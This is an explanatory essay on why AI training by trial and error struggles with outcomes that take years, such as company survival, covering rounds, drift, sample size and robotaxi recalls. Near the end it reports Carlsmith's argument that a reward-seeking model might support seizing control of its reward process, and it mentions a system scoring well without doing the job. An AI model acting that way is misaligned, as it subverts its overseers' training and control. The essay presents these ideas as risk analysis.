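# Can AI systems learn from outcomes that take years? Calendar time and the scarcity of training episodes

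## The argument that years cannot be bought with computing power

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score, and a training procedure makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. This works well when scores come back quickly, as in board games, mathematics and programming. But it takes years to find out whether a new company will survive, whether a school reform helped its students, or whether a drug lengthens lives. Several writers have argued that AI systems cannot learn to produce such outcomes by trial and error, because more computing power does not make the results arrive sooner.

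Suppose a developer wants to train a system to run companies. The system makes decisions for a newly founded firm, and after three years the developer checks whether the firm still exists. The system's score, called the *reward*, is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. One complete attempt, from the first decision to the check, is an *episode*. The system's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose what to do in each situation. In practice, the policy is a large neural network, and training means changing it. The *outcome delay*, L, is the time from the start of an episode to the check, which is three years here.

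The standard mathematics fits this case easily. Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, define the learner's goal as the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards:

η(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the company, every reward before the last is zero, so the sum reduces to a constant times the probability that the firm survives. The learner is therefore looking for the policy that makes survival most likely. Its only direct evidence about that probability comes from firms that have already survived three years or failed to.

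A *rollout* is one run of the model through an episode. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes how a developer can set a thousand agents to work on identical copies of the same unfinished program. Comparing the successful rollouts with the failed ones then shows which choices mattered. This requires a *reset*, which returns the environment to exactly the same starting state. Nobody can reset a company, because a second attempt would need the same customers, rivals and interest rates as the first.

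A *round* is one cycle of acting, waiting for the outcomes and changing the policy based on them. In the company example, a round lasts at least three years. *Sample efficiency* is how much a learner improves per episode. An inefficient learner needs many episodes for a small gain.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy listed three conditions that an environment must meet before an AI system can practise in it (quoted in Willison, 2025). It must be resettable, efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt). The company meets only the last condition, because a check of the commercial register gives an indisputable score, though only after three years.

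### The premises

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Some outcomes resolve only after years.
2. Training by trial and error needs many independent episodes.
3. Computing power speeds up the learner and not the world.
4. So direct training on outcomes that take years stays out of reach, however much computing power a developer has.

The first premise hardly needs defending. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives examples from biology: animal experiments can take months, and experiments on humans often take years, or decades when they study long-term outcomes.

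Premise 2 is an empirical claim about current learners, and it is weaker than it may look. The reason for it is that a single outcome after three years of decisions gives little information about which decisions caused it. A firm may survive because of its pricing, in spite of it, or because a rival went bankrupt. A learner can separate these explanations only by comparing many independent firms, since a hundred firms that all benefited from the same boom provide little more evidence than a few would. Yet human founders seem to learn something from two or three companies. They bring a lifetime of other experience to the task, but their example still means that the number of episodes needed depends on the learner as well as the task.

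The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Amodei imagines millions of copies of AI systems that are more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but he still thinks "the world only moves so fast". Cells and animals run at their own pace, and scientists often need to do experiments in sequence, each building on the last. A large project such as a cancer cure may therefore have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot shorten. Sandberg (2018), reviewing the consequences of faster computation, found that processing speed is still far from its physical limits, while communication and sensing have already reached theirs. If he is right, thinking can keep getting faster relative to the rate at which new information arrives. Sandberg also warns that fast decisions may rest on little data.

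*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives a small everyday example of the same problem. Tom Reed likes a board game that takes about twelve hours, so he plays rarely and spends the weeks between games working out his strategy. About five minutes into the next game, the plan has lost nearly all its predictive value. This example proves nothing about machines, but it separates two resources that are easily confused, since Reed had plenty of time to think but few games to learn from.

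Amodei does not accept that slow outcomes halt progress. He expects intelligence to find ways around such limits over time, for instance by developing a way to learn in a laboratory dish what used to require live animals. Some past delays also had little to do with waiting for results. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for people to realise that they could use it to edit genes. This seems right, and it narrows premise 3 somewhat. A clever learner cannot obtain a three-year survival record in one year, but it may be able to find a faster measurement that serves the same purpose. Whether one exists will differ from case to case.

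The main replies to the argument address different premises. One disputes premise 1 by pointing to early signals, such as a young firm's cash balance after six months or a learned estimate of its chances. The final outcome takes three years, but much of the information in it may be available sooner. Two other replies concern premise 2. Other people's companies have been succeeding and failing for centuries, so perhaps the learner could use past records instead of collecting every episode itself. A more sample-efficient learning algorithm would also need fewer episodes.

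There are two objections to premise 3. First, a developer could launch a thousand firms at once. Each firm would take just as long, but the developer could get more experience by spending more money. Second, the developer could build a simulated economy, where three years would take only as long as the processors need to compute them. Patel calls practice in self-made simulations "dreaming" and considers it much more speculative than his other proposals.

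Transfer is a different sort of reply because it can hold even if the argument is correct. A system that learned to plan from tasks lasting hours might run a company well without ever having trained on a company's survival, and then it would matter very little that direct training is impossible.

Patel imagines an AI system in late 2027 that works alongside a user for a week, receives a thumbs up or thumbs down, and absorbs what it learned that week if the verdict was good. This would add real-world experience that current training leaves out. But the system would wait only a week for feedback, and a user's satisfaction after a week is only weak evidence that a company will exist in three years.

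### Too few episodes, or too few rounds

The claim that there is a ceiling here can mean two things, and the replies just listed do not answer both equally well. It can mean that there are too few episodes, so the learner never sees enough companies to tell a good policy from a bad one. It can also mean that there are too few rounds, because the learner can act on the companies' outcomes only once every three years, however many companies it sees.

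A very rich developer could found 10,000 firms on the same day and have the system run them all. Three years later she would have 10,000 episodes, which may be plenty. But all of them would come from the policy as it stood on the founding day, and the system would have had only one chance to correct itself. Because each round takes three years, she could complete only four in twelve years, whatever her budget.

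Matsushima and colleagues put this in symbols. A learner that deploys a policy I times to gather data, collecting B samples each time, uses I × B samples in total. Most research on efficiency tries to reduce I × B. Their paper focuses on reducing I, arguing that each new policy brings costs and risks in medicine, education or robotics.

Their experiments used simulated robots that have to learn to move. One standard algorithm, SAC, changes its data-gathering policy after every sample and goes through 100,000 to a million deployments. Another, ME-TRPO, needs 100 to 300. The paper's own method, BREMEN, learned successful policies in 5 to 10 deployments of 100,000 or 200,000 samples each. Between deployments, it builds several models of the robot's physics from the data so far and trains the new policy in them, while keeping that policy close to the one that gathered the data. When limited to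 the same few deployments, SAC and ME-TRPO often struggled to make any progress, even with as much data as BREMEN. With unlimited deployments, however, SAC needed substantially fewer samples than BREMEN did.

With a three-year delay per deployment, BREMEN's 5 to 10 deployments would take 15 to 30 years, ME-TRPO's 100 to 300 would take 300 to 900 years, and SAC's would take at least 300,000 years. These figures only give a sense of scale. A robot learning to hop has a much easier task than a system that gets one outcome per company, because the robot gets feedback at every step and can fall over any number of times.

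A learner can need several rounds even when the first batch is large, because a policy only produces data about the situations it reaches. If the system's first 10,000 firms all go bankrupt within a year, they yield plenty of data about early bankruptcy but none about managing a firm in its third year. Matsushima and colleagues note that a single batch is often sufficient when a half-competent policy gathered it, and often insufficient when the policy acted at random. The number of rounds a learner needs therefore depends heavily on how good it is at the start.

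*Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines how few deployments could suffice for learning when a system with many users can collect a large number of samples in a short time. It proves that, without additional assumptions, no fixed number of deployments is enough for every problem. Real tasks may have structure that the worst case lacks, but the result means that a large supply of episodes cannot, in general, substitute for more deployments.

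### Outcome delay is not task length

Outcome delay is different from task length, which is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. If a bank officer spends ten minutes deciding on a five-year loan, the task length is ten minutes and the outcome delay is five years. An AI system working at 10 to 100 times human speed, the range Amodei assumes, would decide in six seconds to a minute, but the bank would still wait five years to learn whether the borrower repaid.

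The mismatch also occurs the other way round. A proof may take a mathematician a month to write, and a proof-checking program can then verify it almost at once. If an AI system writes the proof in an hour, the outcome delay is little more than that hour. So growing skill at such long tasks is not by itself evidence that systems can learn from slow outcomes, although it may be evidence for transfer.

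Patel's examples of skills that are hard to train show how easily different obstacles can be confused. He lists building a business, winning court cases, helping a candidate win an election, and having a profitable day of trading in the markets. A day trader knows the result by evening. Trading is hard to practise because nobody can replay the same day with different trades, and this problem of resets would remain even if every outcome were immediate.

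### Origins, and why the ceiling matters for AI risk

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two ways in which AI could lead to catastrophe. The argument from the calendar descends from the gradual one, in which machine learning makes society better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, at the expense of more important ones. Christiano illustrates this with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep those that work. Such methods suit any goal "that can be easily measured over short time periods". But Christiano thinks that helping Bob find out whether a vote for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants "can't be done by trial and error". It requires an understanding of why an action would have good results. Data still help with that, but only if someone understands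 how to learn from them.

The goals Christiano discusses are hard to pursue for two reasons, which he does not fully separate. Some have results that take a long time to appear, and others have results that no amount of waiting would reveal. For example, he distinguishes reducing reported crime from preventing crime, and a crime that nobody reports will still be missing from the statistics in ten years. The argument about calendar time concerns only the slow results. Company survival is very easy to measure, so it is a good test of the effect of delay alone.

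In 2021 Christiano and the researcher Richard Ngo argued over whether, and how, systems trained on tasks with short feedback would generalize to tasks with long feedback. The two restatements of 2026 focus on calendar time. Patel asks how anyone would train an AI system to build a business when verification may take months or years of action in the world. Reed, who warns readers that his claims are bombastic, argues that skill comes from practice with the real world "in serial time" and that the practice data for most tasks do not exist. He concludes that AI systems that improve themselves inside an isolated data centre would get better at tests but only appear to approach superintelligence. He considers this good news because very capable systems would then have to emerge through slow deployment across the economy, where other people can watch it happen.

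Christiano's reasoning supports a more pessimistic reading of the same limit. If it holds, AI may become very good at improving results that can be measured within days, such as sales, complaints and votes, but remain weak at judging how a policy will affect a city over ten years. People already find short-term goals easier, and machine learning widens the gap by letting them search a huge number of strategies for reaching those goals. A police department with such tools could reduce complaints and increase the public's sense of security without making anyone safer.

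Christiano expects people to notice failures like this for a while and choose better measures. He also expects that correcting the measures will eventually become too complex for human reasoning and will require trial and error, possibly over longer timescales. Institutions would then also have few rounds to learn from. If a government takes five years to discover that a crime statistic no longer reflects the amount of crime, it can correct its choice of statistic about twice in a decade, while the systems that optimise the statistic receive new data every day.

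## How many episodes the calendar allows

To estimate how much experience a system can collect, a developer can start with the outcome delay L and the project's total length T. If each round has to wait for the outcomes of the previous one, at most T/L rounds fit, rounded down. If companies are checked after three years, a ten-year project has time for three rounds. A two-hour task run continuously for the same ten years allows 10 × 365 × 24 / 2 = 43,800 rounds.

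Episodes can overlap, so their number can exceed T/L. Suppose the developer founds r firms a year, spread evenly. By time T, every firm that is at least L years old has a result, so r(T − L) episodes have resolved. If L is three years and r is 100, then after ten years 700 firms have results and another 300 are still running. More money can raise r, but it doesn't change T/L, the number of episodes that can run one after another.

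Staggered founding doesn't get around the limit on rounds, even though after the third year a result comes in every few days and the developer can adjust the policy each time. She founded the first 300 of the 700 firms before there was any result. She founded the next 300, in years four to six, with a policy trained only on results from the first 300. Only the last 100, founded in year seven, started with a policy trained on the results of its earlier corrections. She could also update the policy of firms that are already running, which would improve their later decisions but wouldn't undo the early ones.

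L also cannot exceed the length of the training run. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, gives the example of a run that starts on 1 January and ends on 1 July. The run cannot punish a model for ignoring consequences more than six months away, because no adjustment made by July can depend on what happens afterwards. A six-month project therefore cannot train a model directly on three-year survival, however many firms the project founds.

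### What faster thinking saves

The outcome delay has two parts. World time, w, is the time the agent spends waiting for customers, courts, cells or the weather. Working time, c, is the time the agent itself needs to think and act. Computing power affects only the working time. If the agent becomes s times faster, the delay is

L = w + c/s

and it never falls below w, however large s becomes.

Suppose 2.9 of a firm's three years are world time and the other 0.1 years, about five weeks, are the agent's own work. An agent ten times faster would cut L to 2.91 years, and an infinitely fast one would cut it to 2.9, a saving of about 3%. Ten years would still allow three rounds, and the number of finished episodes would rise from 700 to 710.

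If the two-hour task consists of 119 minutes of programming and one minute of automatic tests, speeding up the programming a hundredfold cuts the task to about 2.2 minutes, so ten years would hold around 2.4 million rounds instead of 43,800. Faster computers therefore widen the gap in experience between quick tasks and slow ones. An agent could also use its speed to think a hundred times longer about each decision. It might then run its firms better from the start, but it would not see their results any sooner.

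The split between w and c is invented here, and for a real company it would be hard to measure. Part of what looks like world time is other people's working time, such as a lawyer drafting a contract or a bank reviewing a loan, and it would shrink if they used fast AI systems too. Faster AI would not shorten the wait to see whether customers come back after two years. Medicine has some of the longest waits. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an overview of the dispute over how quickly AI could improve itself, mentions a possible 60-year wait to learn which medicines slow ageing. Optimists and sceptics in that dispute mostly agree with Amodei that running experiments in sequence would still cause delays.

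### When old lessons expire

So far every finished episode has counted equally, however old. But the world changes, and the success of a firm that opened shops in city centres may be a poor guide to a market that has moved online. This change is called *drift*. The simplest way to account for it is to use a window, counting only episodes that began within the last W years. An episode also needs L years to finish, so only those that began between W and L years ago are usable. There are r(W − L) of them, and none if W is no longer than L.

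Once a project has run for W years, its number of usable results stops growing. At 100 firms a year, with L = 3 and W = 5, the developer has 200 usable results after five years and the same number after fifty. The table shows the number of usable results for several delays, at 100 new episodes a year.

| Outcome delay | Full rounds in 10 years | Finished episodes in 10 years | Usable episodes if W = 5 years |
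|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 120 | 992 | 492 |
| 1 year | 10 | 900 | 400 |
| 3 years | 3 | 700 | 200 |
| 5 years | 2 | 500 | 0 |
| 8 years | 1 | 200 | 0 |

Lengthening the delay from one month to three years reduces the number of finished episodes by less than a third, but it eliminates 39 out of every 40 rounds. Drift then removes most of the remaining episodes. It also creates an exception to the point about speed, because a small reduction in the delay matters a lot when lessons expire almost as soon as they arrive. For example, if W is 3.1 years, cutting L from 3 years to 2.9 doubles the usable stock from 10 firms to 20.

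The case of an empty stock has a counterpart in the theory of recommender systems, which choose what to show users and may learn only much later whether the choice was good. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) considers an environment that changes abruptly every D steps, where D is also the feedback delay. By the time each result arrives, the environment has changed, so the learner never improves. The paper's solution uses early signals whose link to the final outcome stays stable while everything else changes.

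A window with a sharp edge is a simplification, since lessons usually fade. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe the trade-off more exactly. A learner that uses its m most recent observations makes two kinds of error, whose sum is at most of the order of

√(ν/m) + mΔ

Here ν measures how rich a set of rules the learner chooses from, and Δ is the largest change in the world between one observation and the next. Using too few observations leaves the result largely to chance, while using too many includes old ones from a world that has since changed. The best number of observations, m, is proportional to (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), and the error is then of the order of (νΔ)^(1/3). Halving the error therefore requires reducing Δ to an eighth. Starting eight times as many episodes a year would do that, because the world changes less between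 episodes.

Earlier methods required users to specify how fast the world changes, which they seldom know. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm instead keeps doubling its window of recent observations, comparing the newest m with the newest 2m each time. It stops when the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

In their setting, observations arrive immediately. When outcomes take L years, even the newest result comes from an episode that began L years ago. If the world drifts by δ a year, this delay leaves an error of up to δL that more episodes cannot remove. Such comparisons also cannot detect a change that happened within the last L years, because no episode begun since the change has finished.

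The length of W depends on the subject, and the evidence is patchy. Arrests are an example of fast drift. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, used data on 1,057 people from Chicago. They trained statistical models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s. A model with six classic risk factors overpredicted the probability of arrest by about 89%, and one that could draw on 35 features overpredicted it by about 56%. A forecast made at 17 takes about seven years to check. The two groups were born 6 to 17 years apart, and the younger group was already behaving differently by the time the older group's outcomes were known.

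The old models still ranked the younger group by risk almost as accurately as they ranked the older one, even though the risk levels they predicted were badly off. But when Montana and colleagues compared them with models trained on the younger group, the two sets agreed, on average, on only 53% of the people in the riskiest quarter. A learner that only has to pick the better of two options can probably use older episodes than one that has to estimate exact odds.

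Biomedical research seems to change more slowly. *Dyport*, a method for testing programs that propose new biomedical hypotheses, includes a trial that trained models once, on data up to 2015, and tested them on discoveries from 2016 to 2022. Their performance declined gradually. The biology itself presumably changed even less, since much of what changed in those years was the research frontier.

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. Predictions got worse as the model aged in 91% of the 128 pairs, though some weather and hospital models stayed almost as accurate for several years. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after more than a year while a simpler linear model stayed accurate. So W depends partly on the learner,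 and a system that learns stable causes may be able to use older episodes than one that learns passing correlations. But these models forecast things like the next day's temperature, so the results are only indirect evidence about decisions whose outcomes take years.

For companies, W probably differs from lesson to lesson. Firms fail when they run out of cash, as they did a century ago, but advice on which advertising channel to use may be stale within a year. A learner that waits three years for each outcome can still gather evidence on the durable lessons, but its results on advertising channels will come too late to use.

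### Self-driving cars and the length of a round

T/L is an upper limit because it assumes that the next round starts as soon as the outcomes are in. Someone first has to find out what went wrong, change the system, test the change and perhaps get permission. If this takes time g, only T/(L + g) rounds fit. For the three-year company, a g of one year reduces the number of rounds in ten years from three to two.

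In driving, L is tiny but g is not. It is clear within seconds whether a car has got through a junction safely. Yet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, while AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed a few hours. They see the same loop in both cases. Better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the technology. They think the cars took longer because safety limited how much larger each turn of the loop could be than the one before.

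Some of those two decades surely went into inventing new methods, so the comparison with AlphaZero overstates the effect of safety. Episodes are no longer scarce for driverless taxis, and deployment has grown faster than a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor might have expected. Waymo, Google's sister company and the leading operator, gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports from the company's own data that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, and were adding about 50 million each quarter. It also gives 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

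Rounds are still slow. Waymo began offering driverless rides on Californian freeways in November 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the recall notice Waymo later filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, gives the dates of its attempts to correct a single fault. On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones, and the company restricted freeway driving until it had countermeasures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on a recall on 8 June, began updating the software of 3,871 vehicles on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

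On 5 November three of its cars entered another closed construction site, near Burlingame. This was almost seven months after the first incident, and two rounds of correction had not removed the fault. At the rate El Español reports, the fleet must have covered about 70 million miles on roads of all kinds between its return to freeways and the Burlingame incident.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded on 11 November by barring Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, for both testing and service, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix. Waymo said it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A bad outcome can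 therefore also reduce r for the kind of episode the system most needs to learn from.

Regulation requires some steps to happen in sequence. Under rules California adopted in April 2026, a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for commercial deployment (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles. The California DMV counted more than 9 million test miles across all companies in the year to November 2025, or about 50,000 miles every two days. A manufacturer can finish the mileage sooner by using more cars, but it must still complete the phases in order and document a case for the vehicle's safety in each one.

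Road deaths cause a different kind of delay because they are rare. Demonstrating a vehicle's reliability takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions, according to an analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*. At Waymo's rate of roughly 200 million miles a year, the low end takes a year or more and 100 billion miles would take 500 years. A larger fleet would shorten this wait, unlike the wait for a firm to reach its third anniversary, which is the same however many firms are in the portfolio.

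Narayanan and Kapoor compare four self-driving companies that differed in caution. Waymo deployed conservatively and had the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla, which they also class as aggressive, was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Four companies are a small sample, but trying to skip the gates could plausibly lengthen g, since an accident can stop all learning for months. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even stricter limits on experiments on people and organisations, from drug trials to economic policy, because they think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let developers scale these up quickly.

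### What month-long episodes would cost

Developers might try episodes that last between two hours and three years. Elsewhere in *Scheming AIs*, his report on whether AI systems would fake good behaviour during training to gain power, Carlsmith discusses episodes that last a calendar month. He doesn't estimate how many such episodes training could include, but the supply formulas give some idea.

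Ten years allow 120 monthly rounds. With one deployment a month, the simulated robots of Matsushima and colleagues would need 5 to 10 months to learn with BREMEN, 8 to 25 years with ME-TRPO and more than 8,000 years with SAC. Month-long episodes are therefore practical only for a learner that can learn from few rounds. Drift hardly matters over a month, which is short compared with most plausible values of W.

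The other expense is keeping many episodes open at once. If r episodes start each year and each lasts L years, then rL of them are running at any time. A developer who wants 12,000 finished episodes a year needs fewer than three running at a time if each takes two hours. She needs 1,000 if each takes a month, and 36,000 if each involves running a company for three years. The agents may cost little while they wait, but each episode needs its own environment, which may include staff, customers and capital. Scoring mistakes also waste more time when episodes are long. If the first batch of month-long episodes shows that the system can earn a high score without doing the job, the developer has lost a month rather than the afternoon she would have lost with two-hour tasks.

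Carlsmith is more concerned with what such training might do to a model's goals. A year-long episode, like a five-minute one, puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything after it ends. Still, he thinks longer episodes make a model somewhat more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond the episode, because it gets used to reasoning about distant consequences. He calls part of this a hazy intuition. His argument is stronger for a model that wants only its reward within the episode. If the episode lasts a month, such a model has a reason to support any attempt to seize control of the reward process that would increase its reward within the month.

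He considers repeated year-long episodes a poor way to train for a goal like maximising a company's profit over the next year, because "there isn't enough time". He suggests that developers may instead build agents from trained components without training them directly on the long-term result, or reward a model's short-term behaviour according to where they think it will lead.

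## How many episodes a learner needs

A developer who founds 100 firms a year, each taking three years to produce a result, has 700 results after ten years. Only 200 are usable if firms founded more than five years ago no longer offer relevant lessons. Whether that is enough depends on how small the differences the learner has to detect are, and on how much it learns from each result. If current methods need a million results but a perfect learner would need only 700, better algorithms may solve the problem. They can't if even a perfect learner would need a million, because 700 results don't contain enough information.

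### The minimum for an ideal learner

Suppose there are two plans for running a firm. Under plan A, 60% of firms survive for three years, and under plan B, 50% do. The developer doesn't know these figures, so she runs n firms under each plan and compares the survival rates. The difference she observes will vary by luck around its true value of 0.1, with a standard error of

√[(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5)/n] = √(0.49/n)

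She sets two conventional requirements. If the plans were equally good, she should wrongly see a difference at most 5% of the time (5% significance), so she believes only differences larger than 1.96 standard errors. If plan A really is ten points better, she should notice it 80% of the time (80% power), which means that the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. Hence

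0.1 = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.49/n), so n = 2.8² × 0.49/0.1² ≈ 385

She needs 385 firms per plan, or 770 in total. At 100 new firms a year, the last result arrives after 10.7 years. The table shows the same calculation for other differences.

| Survival under the two plans | Firms per plan | Years until the last result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 17 | 3.3 |
| 70% and 50% | 91 | 4.8 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 10.7 |
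| 55% and 50% | 1,562 | 34 |
| 51% and 50% | 39,237 | 788 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many firms. If results stop being useful after five years, the developer never has more than about 100 usable results per plan, which is enough to detect a difference of about 19 points.

These figures depend on how sure she wants to be. If she only has to pick one of the two plans, and accepts picking the worse one 10% of the time, about 80 firms per plan are enough. Prior knowledge that favours one plan lowers the number further. But if a learner sees only whether each firm survived, a cleverer method won't remove the need for many firms, because each firm provides one yes-or-no result that depends mostly on luck.

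The developer can test several decisions on the same firms. It could toss a separate coin for each of ten decisions in every firm, such as whether to price low and whether to hire early, and each of the 770 firms would then count in all ten comparisons. This works as long as the effect of one decision doesn't depend much on the others. Large effects can be found this way with fairly few firms, but most of the thousands of decisions in a firm's life probably change its chances of survival by less than a percentage point. A learner would need tens of thousands of firms to find any one of those effects from survival alone, so 770 firms don't provide enough information.

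### What current training uses

A popular way to train language models by trial and error is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task G times from the same starting point, and a program scores each attempt. The training procedure then compares each score with the group's average. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, write this as

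advantage of rollout i = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

If two of eight attempts at a programming task pass the tests, the average reward is 0.25. The two successes get an advantage of +0.75 and the six failures get −0.25. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

The method is wasteful because every action in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a successful rollout contains a blunder that happened to do no harm, training reinforces the blunder too. These errors average out only over many rollouts, because blunders are more common in failures than in successes.

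A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score, because every advantage is zero. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) gives the probability of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G for a task with success rate p and a group of G rollouts. For a task that the model solves 5% of the time, the probability is 44% with 16 rollouts and 81% with four. The paper's own training therefore used 16 rollouts for tasks that the model had failed in every recent trial, eight for those with mixed results and five for those it always solved. Of 112 tasks that the model had failed in all four initial trials, 70 produced a group with mixed scores on the first pass. Running this many attempts is practical when each takes minutes. For agents, whose attempts take 10 to 100 steps, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends groups of only four to eight, because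 each attempt uses a lot of resources.

The total number of rollouts in a training run is the number of steps times the prompts per step times the rollouts per prompt. *GRASP* (2026), which trains a small model to search documents for answers, used 270 × 64 × 4 = 69,120 rollouts before performance levelled off. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains a model to judge computer code, used 128 × 16 = 2,048 rollouts per step. Its published schedule reaches step 250, for a total of about 512,000 rollouts. Khatri and colleagues trained a model on mathematics for 7,400 steps, which comes to about 5.7 million rollouts at their default of 48 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt.

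These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 770 firms, because choosing between two plans is a far smaller task than learning to search or to solve mathematical problems in general. Still, the gap is wide. Patel describes optimists about current methods as conceding that models are a millionth as sample efficient as humans during training. They reply that developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of uses. That is a reasonable answer about money, but it doesn't shorten the wait for outcomes.

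The same runs also need many steps in sequence. *Beyond the Verdict* limits each episode to half an hour. Its 512,000 episodes could take 29 years if they ran one after another. Because the 2,048 rollouts in each step run in parallel, the 250 steps require at most about five days of waiting for episodes to finish. If each episode took three years, 250 steps would take 750 years, even with 2,048 firms running at once.

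Developers can make a limited number of extra updates per round of episodes. One variant in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a well-known reasoning model, generated 8,192 outputs at a time and split them into 16 batches for 16 successive updates. Developers can also keep updating the model while earlier attempts are unfinished, so that the model being trained is some updates ahead of the one that produced the data. Taylor and Taylor, the founders of the company General Reasoning, report in their talk *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026) that a lag of up to eight updates is normally acceptable. Khatri and colleagues also got their best results with a limit of eight. If the same limit held for firms, the developer could make eight updates every three years, and 250 updates would take about 94 years. Nobody has tested whether it would hold for episodes of that length, and Chengxi Taylor warns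 that training would have to stop and wait if episodes took weeks.

Larger batches can also reduce the number of steps. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a model learns about as much per rollout from large batches as from small ones if the developer adjusts the size of the updates to match. Doubling the batch then roughly halves the number of steps. Without the adjustment, doubling the batch raised the number of rollouts needed by 67%, so the number of steps fell by only about a sixth. Earlier work suggests that extra rollouts add little beyond a critical batch size.

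### Why groups need resets

A group's average is a fair baseline only if all its members start from the same situation. Suppose 80% of firms survive in a rich town and 20% in a poor one. If the developer scores each firm against the overall average of 50%, a survivor in the rich town gets +0.5, although most firms there survive whatever they do. If the developer scores each firm against others in the same town, that survivor gets +0.2 and a survivor in the poor town gets +0.8. This comparison is much fairer, but it requires several attempts at the same situation, and a real company gets only one. With a group size of one (G = 1), the group's average is the firm's own score, so its advantage is always zero and GRPO learns nothing from it.

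Patel concludes that a domain has to be *grindable* as well as checkable, meaning that a developer can run many parallel attempts in a simulator that replays exactly. His evidence comes from computer use, where an AI system operates websites and applications as a person would. Success is easy to check, since an item was either ordered or not, but progress has been slower than in programming. Patel attributes this to the lack of repeatability. A thousand agents cannot practise the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of popular websites instead, but this currently takes a lot of manual work.

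The example fits his argument but does not prove it, because Patel also mentions other causes, such as the shortage of good visual data and the memory that video takes up. He also expects AI systems to become good enough at programming to build the copies themselves, which would soon make computer use easy to practise. He sees no similar solution for court cases and elections.

The inability to reset the world only partly explains why a learner needs many episodes. Medical researchers can't reset a patient, but they learn which drugs work by giving each drug to many patients and averaging out the differences. The calculation of 385 firms per plan works the same way. If the developer could run both plans in identical copies of each town, and plan A added ten points in both towns, she would need about 244 copies per plan instead of 385. That reduction is useful, but it would hardly make an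 impossible comparison possible. Patel traces the need for repetition to the inefficiency of current models.

Some training methods don't need groups. Taylor and Taylor recommend a critic, a second model that estimates how promising each situation is. The developer can then compare a firm's result with the critic's estimate instead of with the results of identical firms. However, the developer has to train the critic too, and its mistakes affect the first model's training.

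### Learning from one example, and from written reflection

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, tested how few tasks a model could learn from. In separate runs, they trained a small mathematics model on single problems, including one about wind pressure on a sail. Training on one well-chosen problem raised the model's score on MATH500, a standard test, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included that one gave the same score.

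This experiment is consistent with the claim that learners need many episodes, because it reduced the number of different tasks but kept the number of attempts as high as in the runs described above. The model attempted its single problem 1,024 times in each step for up to 2,000 steps, or about two million rollouts. Before step 100 it was already solving the problem almost every time, and it continued to improve on other problems for more than a thousand steps after that. The equivalent for companies would be to reset one firm to its founding day two million times.

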